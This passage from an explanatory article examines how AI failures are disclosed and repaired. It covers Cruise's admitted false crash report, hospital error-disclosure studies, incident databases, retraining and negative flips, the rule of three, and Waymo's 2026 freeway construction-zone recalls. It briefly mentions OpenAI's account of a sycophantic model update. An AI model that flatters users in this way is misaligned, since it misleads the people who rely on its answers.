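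Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the case if Cruise met certain conditions for three years.

The two conclusions partly concern different things, because the charge was about the written report, while Quinn Emanuel relied heavily on attempts to play the video. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial. But Cruise formally admitted an intent that its own commissioned review had not found, which is a reason to be cautious about such reviews. Publishing the review still had value, and prosecutors counted it in the company's favour.

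Several of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations would help whether the omissions were deliberate or careless. The firm recommended that a small team run the response until the crisis was over, instead of a chat channel with more than 200 people. It also recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every accident report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learned more.

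### The cost of the error and the cost of the account

Some of what followed came from the car's behaviour and some from the way Cruise described it.

| Consequence | Part due to the driving error | Part due to the incomplete account |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspension of driverless permits, 24 October 2023 | The cars might not respond safely around pedestrians | Cruise did not disclose the second movement |
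| Halt to driverless service everywhere, days later | Cruise used the time to address the fault | Cruise said it needed to rebuild public trust |
| Recall of 950 driving systems, November 2023 | All of it | None |
| Fines of about $2.1 million | None | All of it |
| Departure of 11 staff connected with the briefings | None directly | Most or all of it |

The fines were $1.5 million under a NHTSA consent order, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA also required quarterly meetings and a plan for improving Cruise's reports. Besides giving an incomplete account of this crash, Cruise had by then amended incomplete reports on four others.

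Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more than the fines. The DMV gave the cars' behaviour as a ground for the suspension, separate from the incomplete disclosure, and that ground would have existed even if Cruise had been completely open. Quinn Emanuel therefore overstated the role of disclosure when it called the suspension a direct result of a "self-inflicted wound". Of the eight things the DMV required before considering reinstatement, five concerned safety and only two concerned the incomplete data. NHTSA was also examining three other incidents involving Cruise's cars and pedestrians.

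A full account on 3 October might have led to an earlier suspension. That would have been worse for Cruise in the short term but safer for pedestrians, because its driverless cars kept running with the fault for about three more weeks. An incomplete account can therefore leave people exposed to a danger that regulators don't know about.

Cruise resumed testing with human drivers in 2024, but its driverless taxi service never recovered. In December 2024, GM stopped funding it, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash and its aftermath had set Cruise back more than a year, but nobody can say whether GM would have kept funding the service if Cruise had been candid.

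### What happened when hospitals disclosed errors

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether admitting errors brings lawsuits, because some hospitals began telling patients about them as a matter of policy.

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007), in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients*, predicted that disclosure would probably increase claims. Most patients injured by medical care never sue, and some don't know that an error occurred, so disclosure can prompt more lawsuits than it prevents. In an invented example, 100 patients are injured and three would normally sue. If disclosure persuades half of those three not to sue but prompts 5% of the other 97 to do so, the expected number of lawsuits rises from three to more than six.

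The University of Michigan's health system had better results with a programme, introduced from 2001, of investigating injuries, telling patients about errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it judged that the care had been at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell by about 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and that lawsuits also fell.

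This was a before-and-after study without a comparison group, so it can't show that the programme caused the fall. Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. The programme combined disclosure with offers of money, so the result doesn't show what disclosure would achieve alone.

A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any. This is better evidence than Michigan's figures, although four hospitals are a small sample. The results suggest that hospitals can disclose errors and offer compensation without the surge in claims that Studdert and colleagues expected, but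 they don't show that doing so usually saves money.

### How far this applies to AI

The hospital in the scanner example is in much the same position as Michigan's. It knows who the nine patients are, can speak to each one and can offer compensation. Given the evidence, it has good reason to tell them about the error even if it fears lawsuits.

When a surgeon discloses a mistake, it usually concerns one patient. But if the developer admits that its model fails with a certain contrast setting, every hospital using that setting may find more patients the model missed. If 100 hospitals each found nine, one admission could lead to 900 claims. The prediction by Studdert and colleagues may therefore be more accurate for AI developers than it was for hospitals. But silence would also do more harm, since many of those 900 patients could still benefit from treatment.

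Responsibility for an AI error is also less clear. Michigan's health system employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could apologise and pay without persuading another company to share the blame. A hospital and an AI developer may each wait for the other to accept liability. They could agree in their contract who will tell patients and who will pay initially, then decide later how to split the cost.

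The medical programmes also involved private conversations, so they provide little evidence about public statements. A chatbot's developer may not be able to identify the people who received dangerous advice and may have to rely on a public notice. OpenAI's detailed second account of its sycophantic update earned some praise, but one favourable reception doesn't show that openness generally benefits developers.

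*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined public responses to 962 AI incidents. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. Knowing who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability. People harmed by an obscure product may therefore get no explanation.

### Public records of AI incidents

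Public databases can collect and preserve what companies and reporters disclose about separate failures. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 3,805 reports about them from the press, researchers and official investigations. The database also has a category for "variants", which are events with similar causes, harms and systems to an earlier incident. This category is close to a failure class, and a developer could use it to check whether its supposed edge case had happened elsewhere.

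Editors have to decide by hand which reports describe the same event, and the reports may seem to disagree. After an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, 54 workers were treated according to one headline, and 24 were sent to hospital according to another. Russo and colleagues tested software that compares a new report with past incidents and lists the closest matches for an editor. Using the full description as well as the title improved its ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such software could speed up the work, but it can't supply unpublished facts.

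Databases that rely on news reports repeat the mistakes in those reports. An entry about Cruise based on the coverage of 3 October would have recorded that the car stopped immediately, and a researcher looking for cars that move after a collision would have missed the incident. Editors can add later reports, but only if someone uncovers what happened. Most misread scans never make the news, so these databases don't record them.

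Cybersecurity offers a more useful example of how to share information about technical faults. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system gives each publicly disclosed software weakness a standard identifier, so organisations can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. An AI equivalent could also state the current restriction or fix. The developer of the hospital's model could publish such an entry without naming any patient, and other hospitals could search for their own model and scanner to check whether they are affected.

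## Repairing the fault and returning to service

Radiologists at the hospital in the invented example are still reading every scan from the new machine. Before they can stop, the developer has to repair the model or the rules around it, and the hospital needs evidence that the repair worked. Gathering that evidence often takes longer than making the repair.

### Four kinds of remedy

| Remedy | At the hospital | When it suits | Main weakness |
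|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on new examples | Add scans with the new contrast setting | The training data lacked a type of input | It can break cases that used to work |
| Change a decision rule | Lower the threshold for this scanner | The model ranks cases well, but the rule applied to its scores is wrong | It cannot correct a bad ranking |
| Add a detector that hands over to a person | Send scans with the new contrast setting to radiologists | Software can recognise the suspect inputs, and enough people are available | The detector and the person can both be wrong |
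| Narrow the operating scope for good | Never use the model on this scanner | The situation is rare, or the repair would cost more than it is worth | Users lose the benefit, and somebody has to enforce the limit |

Lowering the threshold has the most predictable effects. It can turn a "healthy" result into a flagged one but never the reverse, so it cannot cause a new miss. It can cause false alarms, which the hospital can count in advance by applying the new threshold to stored scores. In the example, it would catch six of the nine missed patients, leaving three misses in 30, the same 10% as on the older machines. But with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 24%. The developer also chose the threshold by looking at these 30 patients, so it has to check the result on other patients.

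A detector works best when it tests for something specific. The image file records the scanner's software version, so a simple rule can find every suspect scan. A general score for unusual inputs would be less accurate. If the hospital handed over every scan with a squared Mahalanobis distance above 6, radiologists would also receive about 5% of the familiar scans, or 95 a day from the older machines. Handing a case to a person helps only if that person does better than the model, and a remote assistant in Austin failed to do so when they gave a Waymo wrong information about a school bus.

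The hospital could also change the input. Because the scanner stores its original data, software could produce one image with the new contrast for the radiologists and another with the old contrast for the model. This might be cheaper than retraining, but someone would have to check after every scanner update that the software still worked.

### Why retraining on one failure is not enough

After an error, a developer may add the misread case to the training data with the right answer and retrain the model. If the model then gets that case right, this is little evidence that the fault is repaired, because a model with millions of parameters can learn one example without learning to handle what made it difficult.

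The missed scan had the features (1, 2). A retrained model could label a small area around that point as diseased and leave everything else unchanged. It would then still give an 82% probability of "healthy" to another sick patient from the new scanner, with the features (2, 1.7), even though the same contrast setting caused both misses.

Adding examples that share the cause of the error helps if they vary in everything else. The developer could take the original data from several hundred patients, both sick and healthy, and process each scan with both contrast settings. The right answer is the same for both versions, so training on the pairs discourages the model from relying on contrast. If the developer added only sick patients with the new contrast, the model might learn to treat the contrast itself as a sign of disease.

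Some of the nine missed scans should stay out of the training data, because scans used to train the model can't show whether the repair works on new patients.

### Negative flips

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these errors negative flips. If $N$ is the share of cases that become wrong and $P$ the share that become right, the change in the error rate is

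$$E_{\text{new}}-E_{\text{old}} = N-P.$$

Suppose the old model gets 100 of the hospital's 2,000 daily scans wrong and the retrained one gets 80 wrong. The new model may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or it may have corrected 60 ($P$ = 3%) and introduced 40 ($N$ = 2%). The error rate falls by one percentage point either way, so the developer has to compare the two versions case by case to tell which happened.

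Negative flips can occur even if the developer retrains on the same data. Training usually starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in a random order, so two runs can produce models that give different outputs for the same input, especially for kinds of input with few training examples.

Yan and colleagues reduce the problem by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. The weighting matters because a perfect imitation would also copy the old model's faults. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues found that negative flips were also common in language models across a standard set of tasks. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues reduced them by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most remained even in the best case.

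These errors can do more harm than you would expect from their number, because people learn when to trust a system. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a more accurate update can make a person and a model perform worse together if the model starts to fail where the person relies on it. A radiologist who has never seen the model miss a fracture may check its fracture results only briefly.

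The developer needs to test the repaired version on a stored set of cases that the old version handled correctly, including cases from small groups whose errors an average would hide. It should also weigh each new error by the harm it does, since missing a tumour that the old version caught is usually worse than flagging a healthy patient.

### The rule of three

A repaired system that has not failed yet may still fail too often. If the true failure rate is $p$ per use, the chance of $n$ uses in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

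$$(1-p)^n=0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.$$

For a small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The interval used earlier for a single failure left 2.5% at each end. Here the whole 5% goes to the upper end, because only a rate that is too high would justify keeping the restriction.

To show that the failure rate on the new scanner is below one in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 scans without a failure, which would take 300 days at 100 a day. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,400 scans.

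The hospital should also count as failures only the misses that the new contrast causes. The model misses about 10% of sick patients even on the older machines, and one patient in 100 is sick, so its ordinary miss rate is about one in 1,000 scans. No repair to the contrast problem will bring that below one in 10,000. To find the misses that the new contrast causes, the hospital can process each scan with both contrast settings and check whether the model catches the disease with the old setting but not the new one.

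Under this definition, testing can also be faster, because only scans from sick patients can reveal a miss, and they would make up only about 300 of the 30,000. If several hospitals supply archived data from 300 sick patients and the new contrast causes no misses among them, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1% of sick patients. With one sick patient in 100 scans, this is again one miss in 10,000 scans. Collecting the data might take weeks rather than 300 days.

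Driving is much harder to test in this way. With a human rate of one death per 94 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 282 million miles without a death to show at the 95% level that it is at least as safe as human drivers. At two million miles a week, that would take 141 weeks, during which the developer would change the software many times.

### Archived, simulated and staged tests

A developer can test a repaired system on thousands of real archived cases overnight. But those cases may include nothing like the next unusual input, and the developer may already have trained the system on some of them. Recordings are also less useful for testing driving software, because the other cars in a recording will not react if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did.

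Simulation can supply many examples of rare conditions, such as a hundred arrangements of traffic cones at night in the rain. Simulated road users can also react to what the car does. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought of, so it may leave out the sensor faults or odd reflections that cause trouble on a real road. For example, Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors.

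A staged test runs the real system in a controlled physical situation, such as a closed lane on a test track. The test includes the sensors and brakes, but it is slow and expensive, and nobody can stage a serious danger at full scale with real workers. Testers may also make the scene too tidy by placing every cone according to the manual.

The rule of three assumes independent trials that represent normal use. A thousand simulated versions of one closed lane are not independent, because a car that recognises the first may recognise all the others for the same reason. Such tests are good at finding faults but can make the failure rate look lower than it is. The organisation should follow them with supervised trials in real use, either running the system without acting on its outputs or having a person check each result.

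### Criteria for returning to service

An organisation has good grounds to lift a restriction when it can show all of the following:

- It can explain the cause, and the error appears and disappears when testers introduce and remove that cause.
- The repair works on varied examples from the failure class, including some that played no part in making it.
- Case-by-case comparison with the old version shows no unacceptable negative flips.
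- Monitoring would reveal the same failure within days, even if it hurt nobody.
- A written trigger states what will stop the system again and who will stop it.
- Someone outside the team that made the repair, with no stake in a quick return, has approved the decision.

These criteria suit errors that could seriously harm somebody. They are too strict for many small faults, such as a misspelled label on a screen, which does not need outside approval. An organisation in a hurry will probably be tempted to skip the last two criteria.

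Before the model returns to service, the organisation should set a numerical trigger for pausing it again. Suppose radiologists keep reading the new scanner's images alongside the repaired model for 30 days, during which about 30 patients should have the condition. The model should miss about three of them if the repair restored its usual 10% miss rate, and about nine if the repair did nothing. A rule to stop at seven misses would halt a working model about 3% of the time and detect a useless repair 84% of the time. Stopping at six would detect 92% of useless repairs but halt a working model 7% of the time. The trial carries little risk under either rule because the radiologists would find the patients the model missed.

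### Waymo's return to the freeways

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge whether a repair covers the whole class of failures. The table draws on Waymo's recall filings with NHTSA, Rivers' account of its November filing, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
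| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
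| 16 to 29 June | It installs new software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| September | It extends freeway service to Austin |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo halts freeway rides nationally |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall |

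The April restriction ended with operational changes rather than a software recall. Better information about planned closures helps only if somebody knows about the closure in advance, just as Waymo's flood restriction helped only if a warning came before the flooding, so the cars also have to recognise cones and signs themselves.

In May, Waymo's cars failed to act on the cones. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults differ in what they require, since a car that does not recognise a closure may need more training examples, while one that recognises it and enters anyway needs different priorities. Waymo did not report in the filing how many entries each fault caused, and it left the form's separate space for the cause blank.

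One passenger, Elliot Slade, posted that during such an entry his Waymo sped up to freeway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. According to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026), another of his videos showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began. If so, the operator's involvement did not prevent the error.

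### The June remedy

When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA, it described the remedy only as software improvements and additional protocols. The version it filed on 2 July is more specific. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

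This combination was sensible because it addressed both suspected faults and reduced the danger if a car got in anyway. But the filing doesn't include test results, such as how many closures the new software had faced and how often it had failed, or what would make Waymo stop again. The company may have had this information internally, but outsiders could not check it.

Waymo began returning to freeways 17 days after it decided on the recall. Some press reports put the return in July, perhaps because it was gradual. NHTSA's letter *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledged the recall and asked for quarterly reports but did not assess the remedy. Waymo could therefore resume without any public sign of outside approval.

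### The autumn entries

Rivers's account of the November filing mentions no entries between 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, the repaired software went 98 days without a known failure. That would not have proved that the repair worked, because by the rule of three, 98 clean days are still consistent with a failure on one day in every 33. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, and Waymo was extending freeway service to another city during that time. It then had 11 entries in 40 days.

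Waymo broadened its description of the fault over the year, from planned ramp closures in April to freeway construction zones in June and closed freeway lanes in November. The June recall covered only one generation of the driving system, while the second recall covered every driverless vehicle in the fleet. Each description fitted the events Waymo already knew about, which suggests the company may have repaired known examples before it understood the whole class of faults.

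On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. This incident may belong to an even wider class. The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. News accounts don't describe the traffic break as part of a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied.

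### California's order and Waymo's answer

California's DMV judged that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people were working. It cited the traffic break and three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates these entries to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places them a few days later, which would match the three entries of 9 November. The DMV told KQED that the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

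The order covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. Before the DMV lifts it, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter adds in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timetable.

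Waymo says the Route 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries. It attributed the second recall to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times, and called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. When reporters asked about California's order, a spokesperson pointed to a June statement that called reported problems "largely isolated incidents". Waymo had written that statement in response to a CNN investigation into many kinds of robotaxi error, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company also claims 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

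The DMV has the better argument on this point. As with the school buses, an average crash rate is a poor measure of one particular danger, in this case the danger to a worker standing in a closed lane. A short run without injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Even if 24% of such entries hurt somebody, there would be a 5% chance of eleven entries without an injury. Waymo had also already tried temporary restrictions and a software repair.

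The order covers every freeway at every hour, although construction crews close only a few lanes at a time. As a result, Waymo's passengers now face longer journeys on city streets, which have their own risks, including more pedestrians. But Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, so it can still collect the evidence it needs to resume passenger service there.

### Construction zones as a denominator

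During the pause in May, Waymo told Fox Business that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). That is at least 380,000 passages over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. With 13 known entries, the failure rate would be about one in 29,000.

That rate is misleading because the 10,000 passages include roads other than freeways. Most of Waymo's driving is on city streets, where a car may pass slowly beside a few cones. Even on a freeway, a car that stays in an open lane next to roadworks may never have been able to enter a closed one. The right denominator is the number of times a car on a freeway came to a closed lane or ramp that it could have entered.

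Waymo has not published that number, but hypothetical figures show how much it matters. If 1% of the passages were on freeways, the rate would be about one in 290. If only a tenth of those involved a closure the car could have entered, the rate would be one in 29. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the period, which would further reduce the number of relevant encounters.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, so the risk to workers depends on how many cars pass a confusing closure before somebody notices. A rule that diverted all other cars after the first entry could have prevented many of the later ones, whatever each car's failure rate.

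Waymo's cars would need to encounter 3,000 closures they could enter, without entering any, to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo can collect some of these encounters with staff at the wheel, but if a driver takes over early, testers have to judge what the car would have done. When Rivers reported on the recall on 30 November 2026, Waymo was still working on the remedy and its driverless cars remained off the freeways.
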